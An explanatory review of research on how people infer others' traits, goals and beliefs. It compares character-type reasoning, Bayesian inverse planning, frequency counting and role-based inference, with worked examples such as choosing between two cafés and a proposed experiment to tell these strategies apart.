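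The model also explains results that don't fit the idea that people simply overrate character. In an experiment by Quattrone, people read an essay on legalising marijuana by someone they knew already held the opinion it expressed. They still thought the experimenters had probably put some pressure on the author. This is the correspondence bias in reverse, and it makes sense if opinions don't completely determine what people write. In another study, people read a weak essay for legalisation by someone who had to take that side, and thought the author was probably against it. This makes sense if the instruction pushes everyone towards writing a strong essay, because a weak one is then evidence that the author was reluctant.

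Walker and colleagues chose the strengths of the situations rather than fitting them to the data, so they show that sensible reasoning can produce the pattern, but not that people reason this way. They cite a study by Morris and Larrick, who repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities. The participants' judgements of the essay's author were consistent with their estimates.

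But people can reason well from a mistaken view of the situation. If 95% of opponents would write the essay, you should learn almost nothing about the author's view from it, but someone who thinks the figure is only 75% will still lean towards calling the author a supporter. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure. The students in Nisbett and Borgida's experiment apparently did, since they expected people to help much more quickly than they actually did.

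Observers' judgements in another classic experiment are harder to justify. Ross and colleagues had some people make up difficult quiz questions and others try to answer them. Observers rated the questioners as more intelligent than the answerers, though the experimenters had assigned the roles arbitrarily and anyone can ask about things they happen to know. Walker and colleagues left this experiment out because their model doesn't cover several people's behaviour at once.

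### Getting to know someone

Westra accepts that people often misjudge strangers but denies that this makes them bad judges of character in general. If a trait is a pattern across many situations, people can't be expected to learn much about it from one essay or one quiz. He compares experiments that rely on such evidence to testing eyesight in the dark.

His main evidence is a 2010 review by Connelly and Ones, which covered 263 samples and 44,178 people whose personalities others had rated. The ratings agreed best with one another, and with people's ratings of themselves, when the raters knew the person well. Romantic partners did best, followed by family and friends, then colleagues and casual acquaintances. Knowing the person well mattered most for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, while even strangers agreed fairly well about extraversion.

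Shared stereotypes alone would not explain why friends agree about a person more than strangers do. Biesanz and colleagues separated what raters believed about people in general from what they knew about the particular person. Only their knowledge of the particular person improved with time.

The philosopher Jonathan Webber anticipated a different objection, that you may know only how your friends behave in the situations where you usually see them. Westra replies that siblings and romantic partners see a person in different situations but still tend to agree about what she is like. This is good evidence that they have noticed something general about her. It doesn't show that they could predict what she will do next, and Westra notes that other people's ratings of a person match other ratings better than they predict specific behaviour.

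Close acquaintances may also learn a person's "if-then" profile. Chen (2003) asked people to complete sentences such as "if Amy is at a party, then…" about their romantic partner, someone less important to them, and a stereotypical kind of person. Participants explained their partner's reactions more often by what the partner was thinking or feeling, and were more confident in those explanations. The study didn't test whether the explanations were right, but suggests people rely less on a general type as they get to know someone.

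## Structured Bayesian models: inferring goals, beliefs and costs

You can explain your partner's reaction by what he was thinking without deciding what type of person he is. Inverse planning turns such explanations into a calculation that works backwards from an action to the wants and beliefs behind it.

The observer first needs a rule for what someone with particular wants would do. Most of these models use:

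value of an option = reward − cost

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum over all the options of exp(β × value)

Here exp(x) means eˣ, where e is about 2.718, so people choose better options more often but could choose any of them. The number β sets how reliably they choose the best one. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make a mistake. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes β as the observer's belief about how well other people choose, so an observer can be wrong about it.

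This rule gives the fit of each hypothesis about the person's wants, and Bayes' rule does the rest.

### Two cafés

Suppose Lena walks past café A and buys her coffee at café B. Going to A would have cost her 1, in time and effort, and going to B costs her 3. You consider three equally likely hypotheses about how much she enjoys the coffee at each, and β is 1:

| Hypothesis | Reward (A, B) | Value after costs (A, B) | Chance of choosing B | Probability after she chooses B |
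|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 4, 0 | 3, −3 | .002 | .002 |
| Likes both equally | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | .12 | .12 |
| Prefers B | 0, 4 | −1, 1 | .88 | .88 |

(The last two columns match only because the three chances happen to add up to about 1.)

If she had gone to A, you would have learned less. Someone who prefers A would usually go there, but so would someone who likes both cafés equally, because A is closer. The probabilities would be .50 that she prefers A, .44 that she likes both equally and .06 that she prefers B.

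You can also predict what Lena will do when the costs change. As in the character-type model, you average over the hypotheses, but you recalculate each chance from the new costs. If she moves house and the distances swap, the chance that she chooses B is .98. If roadworks raise the cost of B to 7 and A still costs 1, the chance is only about .10, although you still think she prefers B. If you had remembered only that Lena is a "B customer", you would have no reason to change your prediction in either case.

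Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used an early version of the method to predict what someone would do in a new situation. Shum and colleagues argue that an observer couldn't predict how a person would adapt to circumstances nobody has seen her act in without some assumption that she plans sensibly.

The conclusion about Lena depends heavily on β. If you think people are careless about where they buy coffee and set β to .25, the probability that she prefers B is only .53. If you set β to 3, it is more than .99.

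Lena may also not know that café A exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that she would then go to B whichever café she prefers. After she chooses B, the chance that she doesn't know about A rises to 25%, and the chance that she prefers B is 74% instead of 88%. Her preferences and her beliefs could each explain why she went to B, so you have to judge them together.

### What children infer from costs

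The naïve utility calculus of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues predicts that choosing to do something demanding reveals more about what someone wants than choosing something easy, as it did with Lena. Refusing an easy request, however, reveals more than refusing a demanding one. If your colleague won't spend five minutes holding a door open, she probably doesn't much want to help you, but if she won't give up a weekend, you can't conclude much.

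In one of their experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children judged that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and a second puppet liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

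Two-year-olds seem to consider how much effort an action takes when they judge character. They watched one puppet start a musical toy easily and another start it only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the more competent puppet but judged the less competent one to be nicer.

Even younger children take account of how common things are. If someone pulls three toy frogs out of a box that contains mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that she prefers frogs, but not if the box contains mostly frogs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain this by cost, because someone with no preference would take whatever was easiest to reach. The proportion of frogs affects the fit, by determining how likely she would be to pull out three frogs if she had no preference. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the proportion of engineers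 instead affected the prior odds.

These experiments show that children consider costs, but they don't show that children do anything like the arithmetic for the two cafés. A child could pick out the puppet that can't climb by thinking "it would have taken the crackers if it could". To test for that arithmetic, researchers need many judgements to compare with exact predictions.

### Mazes and food trucks

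Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, collected judgements of this kind. In their first experiment, 16 people watched an "alien", shown as a moving dot, head through a simple maze towards one of three places marked A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be going to B, because the gap would have been a shortcut there.

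The second experiment asked another 16 people what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on its path. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared people's average judgements with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule, which assumes that the goal is whatever the alien has just moved towards. The table shows the correlations:

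| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| A goal that can change | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| Simple rule (latest direction) | .96 | .91 | .54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths made the goal fairly obvious. It failed mainly in cases like the wall with a gap. At one point the alien's latest steps fit A and B equally well, but people who had seen it go around the wall thought A was nearly twice as likely as B.

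The simple rule did much worse at predicting new routes. People who saw an alien make the same detour from several starting points expected it to make the detour again. Similarly, if a neighbour always goes home by the same corner, you might work out that they buy groceries there.

You could explain any path by inventing enough stops along the way. The model limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a stop is the better explanation only when the detour is long or the alien repeats it.

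No single version of inverse planning was best in all three experiments. The researchers also chose which goals were possible and fitted β to each experiment separately, and the best-fitting values ranged from 0.5 to 5. The high correlations therefore support a family of models more than any particular one.

Beliefs matter more in a later study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, where a Lebanese truck is parked, then returns to the Korean one. Observers thought that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck isn't in the scene, so they couldn't have worked out his goal from what he was walking towards.

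Sixteen people judged 73 scenarios like this one. The full model updates the student's beliefs according to what he can see from each spot. These are its correlations with people's average judgements, and those of its rivals:

| Model | What he wants | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | .91 | .78 |
| Assumes he knows where every truck is | .72 | −.02 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | .75 | .10 |
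| Rule based on his movements | .62 | .77 |

The movement rule predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, though most of its predictions fell into two clusters, and the researchers had to fit its weights to people's ratings. It did worse in a second experiment, where 176 people saw only the person's path and worked out which food cart was in each of three places. They knew which food he liked best and that some carts might be closed. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at .91, and the movement rule's at .61. So people seem to reason about what someone saw and wanted even when the question is only about where the carts are.

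These experiments are a weak test of whether people use base rates. The researchers gave the model roughly equal prior probabilities for the different wants and beliefs, so someone who neglects base rates would reach about the same answers as someone who uses them. The people who ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers could have done very well on the food-truck task.

### Where character types fit

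A character type can be part of an inverse-planning model if it sets the prior probabilities. Suppose there are two types of coffee drinker. Among enthusiasts, 10% prefer café A, 20% like both equally and 70% prefer B. Among commuters, the figures are 20%, 70% and 10%. Before you have seen someone choose, you can already predict how likely she is to go to B:

| | A costs 1, B costs 3 | A costs 3, B costs 1 | A costs 1, B costs 7 |
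|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | .64 | .89 | .08 |
| Commuter | .17 | .74 | .01 |

This makes types much easier to learn. In the earlier example, 5 types and 20 kinds of situation required 100 probabilities for one behaviour. Here you only need to know what people of each type want, and can calculate what they will do from that and the costs.

The evidence also changes your opinion of Lena's type. If the two types are equally common and Lena walks past A to get to B, the probability that she is an enthusiast rises from .50 to .79. But once you know how much she likes each café, knowing her type doesn't change your prediction of which one she will choose.

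Westra describes a similar hierarchy in words. If you want a glass of water, you form smaller goals, such as fetching a glass and opening the fridge, and each of these leads to particular movements. An observer can work down the same hierarchy to predict what you will do. If she thinks you are getting a drink, she considers the tap and the fridge and ignores the possibility that you are emptying the dishwasher. If you then do something unexpected, she revises her ideas further up the hierarchy.

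Traits are at the top of the hierarchy, and a stereotype supplies a cluster of them, often including how warm and how competent the group's members seem.

Westra's evidence includes a study by Condry and Ross in which students watched a video of two children playing roughly in snow jackets that hid their sex. Students who thought both children were boys rated the play as less aggressive than students who thought one or both were girls. Mock jurors also find children's eyewitness testimony less credible than identical testimony from adults, as though children were more likely to have false beliefs about what happened.

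A stereotype could also affect ratings of aggression directly, without any thought about intentions. Westra thinks this kind of explanation is implausible for similar studies of children's moral judgements, but accepts that researchers haven't completely ruled it out. His account is informal, so it doesn't predict how much a stereotype should change a judgement.

People may not need types to predict selfish or generous behaviour. In experiments by Stanley and colleagues, participants repeatedly predicted which of two splits of money another player would choose. The researchers' model places motives on continuous scales and starts with a bell curve of probability for each motive. After each choice, it gives more weight to the combinations of motives that made that choice likely.

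This model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted players into discrete types. That is strong evidence against types in this task, but the task suits continuous scales because participants saw exact payoffs and met the same player many times, whereas you may know only one or two facts about a new colleague.

At first, participants also wrongly expected players to dislike being behind more than being ahead. When people made the choices themselves, they disliked being ahead more.

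### Relationships

Other researchers have extended inverse planning to goals that involve more than one person. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people decide whether someone is helping or hindering another person who is trying to get up a hill or open a box. Shum and colleagues showed 37 people scenes in which three hunters could each catch a hare for 1 point or cooperate to catch a stag for 20 points. Their model's inferences about who was working with whom closely matched the participants' inferences.

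Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added the relationship itself, in a paper from September 2026. If two people bite from the same burrito, you would probably guess that they are a couple or close friends. The model treats the pair as a single planner, and an awkward relationship as a cost, much like a long walk:

cost = effort + discomfort

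discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, whatever their relationship. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly it reduces the discomfort. Suppose that biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4, and that cutting it in half has no risk but takes the effort of finding a knife. If β and γ are both 1, the chance that the pair will share bites is:

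| | Acquaintances (intimacy .1) | Couple (intimacy .9) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife nearby (effort 1) | .07 | .65 | 9.3 |
| Knife far away (effort 4) | .60 | .97 | 1.6 |

If two people share bites of food when a knife is within reach, that is good evidence that they are a couple, because without a knife even acquaintances might do it.

People's judgements followed this pattern in six experiments with 1,554 participants in total. They inferred less intimacy from shared bites when the pair badly wanted the food or when the alternative was difficult. If they already knew the relationship was formal, they took sharing as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food. The model's predictions correlated with average judgements at about .99. When the researchers set the model's weights using only the food experiments, the correlation was still .977 for other kinds of exposure,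 such as sharing a sleeping bag or comparing salaries.

The comparison models were fairly easy to beat. One left out discomfort, and the other left out both effort and how much the pair wanted the food. The experiments varied all of these factors, so the results show that people consider all of them. The results are weaker evidence that people combine the factors using this particular formula.

### Too many plans

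Inverse planning can take a lot of calculation. If each of six motives has nine possible levels, there are 531,441 combinations to reconsider after every choice a person makes. Finding the best plan for someone who doesn't know everything about her surroundings is also too hard to do exactly, except in small problems.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found that people depart from full inverse planning when there are many possible plans. In their study, 47 adults in Japan saw part of the path an agent took while collecting coloured shapes to build something. There were several copies of each shape, so the agent could build the same thing in many ways. Participants rated how likely each of four finished products was to be the agent's goal.

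A full inverse planner infers a goal by working out how likely someone who wanted a particular product would be to take this path from the start. If there was a much shorter way to collect the parts for it, that product is probably not the goal. Participants seemed to care more about which plans were easy to predict from where the agent was now. Their average ratings correlated at .765 with the full model and at .916 with a model that favours easily predicted plans. The full model did worse on tasks where the agent still had more kinds of shape to collect.

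In the 2009 mazes, people noticed that an alien heading for B would have used the gap. They seem to make that kind of inference when there are one or two other routes to consider, but not when there are dozens.

The study used only nine tasks, which the researchers designed so that the two models would disagree. Most participants matched the model that favours predictable plans, but some were closer to full inverse planning. For individual participants, the average correlation was only .513 with the full model, and .738 with the other model when the researchers adjusted the strength of its bias to each person. Correlations with average ratings, like those in the maze and truck experiments, can therefore make people look more alike than they are.

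One main reply from defenders of inverse planning is that the model describes the problem people solve and the answers they reach, not the mental steps they take. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that an observer might guess a person's beliefs, use them to infer what the person wants, and then use those wants to improve the guess about beliefs. Stanley and colleagues replaced their full grid of motives with a sample of points and got almost identical results, with correlations above .993. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because any answer that differs from the model's could be attributed to a rough shortcut. Nakahashi and Yamada's results are useful because they identify a particular shortcut and the conditions in which people use it.

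The other reply is that people consider only a few options at a time. In Westra's hierarchy, for example, a likely goal rules out most of the smaller ones. He adds that people don't need to represent every possibility. They may think of some more readily than others. People may also have strategies that take less computation and avoid planning altogether, such as relying on another person's role or on a routine she seems to follow.

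### Where the hypotheses come from

If people consider only a few options, a theory has to explain which ones. In the café example, I chose the three hypotheses, and in most experiments the researchers choose them. In the maze experiments, for example, they marked the possible goals with letters. In ordinary life, nobody gives you a list of the possible reasons why a colleague missed a deadline.

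Chen and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They gave each story to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which listed other things the pair could have done and scored each option for effort, risk and how well it would satisfy the pair. The planning model used only this short list. This shows that inverse planning can work with everyday stories without a researcher writing out every option by hand. The researchers don't claim that people think of options in the same way, so how people do it is still an open question. Character types are one possible answer, since "free-rider" immediately suggests some motives for a missed deadline and not others.

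### People who don't act sensibly

People often make choices that don't maximise reward minus cost. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that the naïve utility calculus could still be right, because it is a theory of how people *think* others choose. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues add that this expectation might explain why people find experiments on irrational choices so surprising.

This defends the theory as an account of how people reason about others, but it also suggests that observers will make systematic mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of someone who wanted to help but planned badly. An observer who assumes sensible planning will conclude that this person didn't care enough. Such mistakes may be one source of the correspondence bias.

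The number β helps only a little, because it treats mistakes as random, whereas habits, forgetfulness and overconfidence push people in particular directions. The 2017 study also left out five of its 78 scenarios because no sensible person would have acted as the student did, so its correlations don't show how people interpret senseless behaviour.

An observer could deal with this by adding hypotheses about how people plan. If your colleague promised to help on Saturday and didn't come, she may have decided it wasn't worth the effort, or she may be forgetful. To judge which is more likely, you would need to know how common forgetful people are and how often they miss something they care about.

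## Tests that set simple strategies against structured models

You could predict whether your colleague will help on Saturday by counting how often she has helped before, or by asking what people of her type usually do. Neither strategy requires working out what she wants, as inverse planning does. If nothing much has changed, all three methods will often give about the same answer, so researchers have to look for cases where they disagree.

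Simple strategies and inverse planning can make different predictions when costs change. If you mention that your new flat is on the fifth floor, an inverse planner will lower their estimate of how likely your colleague is to help you move, but someone who only counts her past favours won't. Predictions can also differ in a new situation. If your colleague has never had the chance to lend anyone money, you have nothing to count, and her type helps only if you know how people of that type treat money. An inverse planner can guess from what she seems to want and what lending would cost her.

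Types should work best when there is very little evidence. If a colleague misses one deadline, people can guess her type, but an inverse planner with no prior expectations can infer little about what else she will do. Time pressure should also favour simple strategies, because planning takes calculation. If people reason about planning when they have time but rely on types or counts of past behaviour when hurried, drawbacks such as effort should affect their hurried predictions less.

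### Counting choices

In their 2025 paper with the volunteer who paints walls, Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer motives from choices or just count the choices. Participants read about Teal, a freelance worker who picks one of two tasks every hour. Two of the four possible tasks pay a fixed amount and two pay nothing, but Teal may enjoy any of them. Participants saw four of Teal's choices, then rated how much Teal cared about the job and liked each task.

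The structured model works backwards from Teal's choices to likings and bonuses, like inverse planning. A task's value is how much Teal likes it, plus a bonus if it is paid, and the bonus is bigger if Teal cares more about the job. Out of many combinations of likings and bonuses, the model gives more weight to those that make Teal's choices probable.

The researchers compared this with two simple strategies. Frequency tracking counts how many times Teal chose a task. Ratio tracking divides that count by the number of times the task was available. If Teal picks microscope work two of the four times it is available and painting the only time it is available, frequency tracking ranks microscope work first and ratio tracking ranks painting first.

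The structured model also accounts for pay, which partly explains why someone picks a paid task. In the model, likings run from −1 to 1 and the bonus from 0 to 1. If Teal never chooses by mistake, picking a paid task over an unpaid one implies an average liking of .19 for the chosen task, while picking the unpaid one implies .46. Both simple strategies would give the chosen task the same score whether or not it was paid.

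Fifty adults took part in each of two experiments. These are the correlations between their average ratings and each model:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured model | .87 | .16 |
| Ratio tracking | .89 | .31 |
| Frequency tracking | .92 | .95 |

The differences in the first experiment could be due to chance, and the models' estimates were too similar for the experiment to distinguish between the models. For the second experiment, the researchers went through 1,365 possible sets of choices and picked 20 for which the structured model's estimates were almost uncorrelated with those of the simple strategies.

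Frequency tracking matched people's judgments much better than the structured models did. People seem to have judged how much Teal liked each task mostly by how often Teal chose it, with little regard for how often Teal turned it down. This is odd, since even 20-month-olds consider what else was in the box when someone pulls out toy frogs. Rating five things in each of 20 rounds may have encouraged people to take shortcuts.

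The researchers still concluded that people mix strategies, because counting did not fully explain people's ratings. With only four choices, there are few possible counts, so many tasks come out as equally liked. When Teal had chosen a paid and an unpaid task equally often, people tended to think Teal liked the paid one less, as the structured model predicts. Among tasks with the same count, that model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at more than .70 in two of the four largest groups, but only weakly in the other two.

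Perhaps people start with a quick count and then adjust it by thinking about motives. But Baker and colleagues accept that people may just count in a better way, with no Bayesian inference. Someone who counted choices and subtracted a little for paid tasks would give nearly the same ratings.

The correlation of .16 also understates how well the structured model would do in ordinary cases, because the researchers chose unusual ones. Over all 1,365 sets of choices, the model's estimates correlated at .74 with frequency tracking. Frequency tracking is therefore often a reasonable substitute for working out someone's motives, which may be why people do it.

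### When the past doesn't cover the question

Counting did worse in an experiment in *Inferring the internal structure of groups through the integration of statistical learning* (Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2026). Participants watched short animations of five office workers who gave one another orders, invited one another out or asked for advice. They then learned that one worker would be away the next day and judged whom another worker would approach.

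The researchers' structured model sorts the workers into positions, using a version of the Chinese restaurant process, and works out how the positions are related. It also includes expectations about particular relationships, for example that superiors usually give orders to subordinates. In one animation, Pink and Blue gave orders to Yellow, and Yellow gave orders to Green and Grey. When Yellow was away, people expected Pink to give the task to Green or Grey, and thought Blue was the least likely choice. If Pink had only ever given orders to Yellow, counting Pink's orders couldn't produce this answer.

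The researchers again chose cases where their structured model and a frequency count made different predictions. This time the structured model did well, with correlations of .83 for orders, .92 for invitations and .81 for advice. The count's correlation for orders was .53, which was not reliably lower than the model's, and its correlations for invitations and advice were negative.

In a further experiment, people saw only six interactions of mixed kinds and judged who had persuaded a worker to see a film, do an extra shift or take a class. The structured model clearly outperformed counting only for the film. Davis and colleagues suggest that people had so little evidence that they had to rely partly on counting. The workers were coloured figures, so participants had no character types to use.

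The results may differ partly because participants rated Teal's liking for tasks they had already seen Teal accept or refuse, whereas the office workers faced a new situation. People may count past choices when those choices cover the question, and reason about the structure when they don't. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

Inferences about effort also show the limits of a simple rule, such as "people who share bites of food are close." In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants who didn't know where the knife was and saw a pair share bites thought both that the pair were close and that a knife was hard to get. The rule can't explain the second conclusion.

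### Roles and character types

Teal's bonus for paid work is a simple version of a larger idea proposed by Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, who think people reason about roles as well as minds. They propose that people do this by representing a group as a set of connected roles. They think this ability appears early in childhood and that other social species have a basic form of it.

Roles and character types both let you predict many behaviours from one label, but a role belongs to a position rather than a particular person. When a cashier's shift ends, you expect the same of whoever takes over the till. A type stays with the person, so if you think the cashier is a free-rider, you will probably expect her to be one at home too. Roles also involve rules, so a cashier who takes your gum has done something wrong, while a helper who won't help may just be less helpful than you thought.

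An experiment in a later version of the reading-time study by Baker and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested whether people treat those in the same role as interchangeable. Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work* describes this version. In one story, a truck blocks your car, and you complain to someone ten minutes later. Across three such stories, people read the final phrase in about 1,352 milliseconds when a second person in the same role, such as another postal worker, had replaced the first. They took about 1,566 milliseconds when one customer had replaced another, and 1,328 when the same customer was there throughout.

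So readers seem to accept one postal worker in place of another. The researchers did not claim that reasoning about roles is faster than reasoning about minds. They also found that people read more slowly when a fellow patient, rather than a doctor, mentioned the ulcer in "your" stomach. This result is less secure, because the difference disappears under the researchers' planned rule for excluding outliers. They dropped that rule because it removed the slow readings they were looking for.

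You could test whether people distinguish a person from her role by asking them to predict what she will do outside it. Suppose Teal values microscope work at .2 and painting at .4, and paid work gets a bonus of .5. At work, the microscope is worth .7 to her, so she usually picks it. On a day off, it is worth only .2, so she will probably paint. Someone who only counts Teal's past choices would predict the microscope in both cases, and someone who has decided that she is the dutiful type might too. Baker and colleagues plan to run a test of this kind.

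### People as short programs

People also follow routines that you can predict without thinking about their wishes, such as waiting for a green light before crossing the road. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent such routines as short computer programs. Their system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of someone's moves and has it write many programs that could have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give each program a probability and predicts the next move by averaging the predictions of the most likely programs.

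This is the same arithmetic as in the character-type model, with programs instead of types. Suppose there are six possible moves, and people depart from their program 10% of the time. The program's predicted move then has a probability of .90, and each of the other five has a probability of .02. Whenever one program predicts a move correctly and another does not, the odds between them change by a factor of 45. A few moves can therefore rule out many programs.

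To test this on people, the researchers had 10 participants act out 10 routines in a simple game with coloured blocks on a grid. One was to patrol the grid clockwise, and another was to move all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people saw the first 20 moves of a game and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these people. It was more accurate than three other computer methods:

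- Behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to copy the moves of earlier players.
- A version of inverse planning in which a language model suggests possible goals and beliefs.
- Simply asking a language model for the next move.

ROTE also did better than these methods when a computer-controlled player moved to a new grid, though it was less accurate there than on the original grid. It reused its existing programs without writing new ones, which also made it fast at predicting many moves ahead.

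These results show that you can sometimes predict people well without working out what they want, but are weak evidence that people predict each other this way. The players were acting out routines, which suits a method designed to find routines. The inverse-planning method was also only one version, run on fairly small language models, so a better version might have matched ROTE.

ROTE predicted repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, better than people did, while people were better at predicting the clockwise patrol and goals such as moving the pink blocks. If people used programs like ROTE's, you would expect them to find the same routines easy. Jha and colleagues leave open whether ROTE's programs resemble how people think about others. They suggest that inverse planning may be better suited to complicated situations where someone can't see everything around them.

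### Reusing old conclusions

People might use simple strategies that they learned from earlier, more careful reasoning. Cognitive scientists call this amortised inference, because it spreads the effort of working something out over many later uses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) credits the name to Gershman and Goodman and describes the idea as learning a reusable approximation that takes less computation than the original inference. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes it as training a model to produce approximate conclusions from observations, which is more flexible than remembering a list of answers.

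Suppose you have worked out, over the years, why dozens of colleagues missed deadlines. You might then go straight from "missed it and said nothing" to "doesn't care much about other people's time". A character type could be a set of such conclusions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the ratings of Teal may have a similar explanation, in which people start with a quick estimate and refine it with Bayesian inference.

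Amortised inference would be quick and usually accurate in familiar conditions, but it could fail when conditions change. If people have learned to go straight from "tinkerer" to "engineer", that could explain why they make so little use of the pool when they judge Jack. Their conclusion would still reflect the base rates they grew up with. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

People might also make quick guesses and then use inverse planning to reject the bad ones. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people guessed which word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. If the person puts an I on top of N and K, you might guess "pink". If she then puts a T on top of the P, you should probably drop that guess, because she has covered a letter she would need.

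The researchers measured how far each model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that combined quick guesses with inverse planning scored .35 when it kept only two guesses at a time. Full inverse planning over hundreds of words scored .31, and quick guesses alone scored between .30 and .32. These differences are small, and the guesses of one half of the participants overlapped with the other half's by only .44. Better evidence is that, on puzzles where the obvious guess made no sense given the person's moves, people were considerably more accurate than the model that used only quick guesses.

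A character type could supply the quick guess. If you think of your colleague as a "free-rider", you might guess that she didn't care about the deadline. Then you learn that she stayed until midnight to finish someone else's report, and you look for another explanation. People may be slow to do this if they cling to their first guess, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found they sometimes did with misleading words.

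### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the character-type model. Counting how often Teal paints doesn't show how Teal treats friends, and ROTE's programs describe how someone plays a particular game. The Minecraft study used character types but didn't compare them with inverse planning. Stanley and colleagues did compare types with continuous motives, but only for choices about money. No study seems to have compared a full character-type model with inverse planning.

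An experiment could do this by teaching people the types. Suppose participants get to know 30 employees of an invented company, without being told that there are two types. Twenty employees belong to a type in which 90% walk lost visitors to the station, which takes 10 minutes, and 80% drink tea. The other ten belong to a type in which 20% walk visitors to the station and 10% drink tea. Participants then see a new employee, Max, walk a visitor to the station. Different strategies predict different things about him:

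| Strategy | Max drinks tea | He walks the next visitor | He walks a visitor if it takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting Max's own acts | .57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Types that store behaviours | .73 | .83 | .83 |
| Inverse planning without types | .57 | .83 | .28 |
| Inverse planning with types | .73 | .83 | .28 |

(The last column assumes that the longer walk adds 3 to the cost and that β is 1. The planner without types knows how willing people are to help, but sees no connection between that and tea. Where a strategy has no information about Max's drinks, I have used the proportion of tea drinkers in the company.)

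The tea question tests whether people use types, and the hour-long walk tests whether they consider the time and effort involved. Asking only whether Max will walk the next visitor wouldn't distinguish the last three strategies.

People could also get .73 by remembering what proportion of the employees who walked visitors to the station drank tea. To prevent this, the researchers could make sure that participants never learn whether the same employee does both. They could link the two habits through a third that differs between the types, such as eating lunch alone.

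To test for base-rate neglect, the researchers could tell participants that Max works at another branch, where the proportions of the two types are reversed. The right answer to the tea question would then be .58, but someone who ignores base rates would give the same answer for both branches.

Finally, the researchers could give half the participants only a few seconds to answer. If people rely on types when they are in a hurry, these participants' answers about the hour-long walk should move from .28 towards .83, and their answers about tea should stay near .73. Each participant would need to make many predictions about different employees, so that the researchers could look at individual strategies as well as averages.
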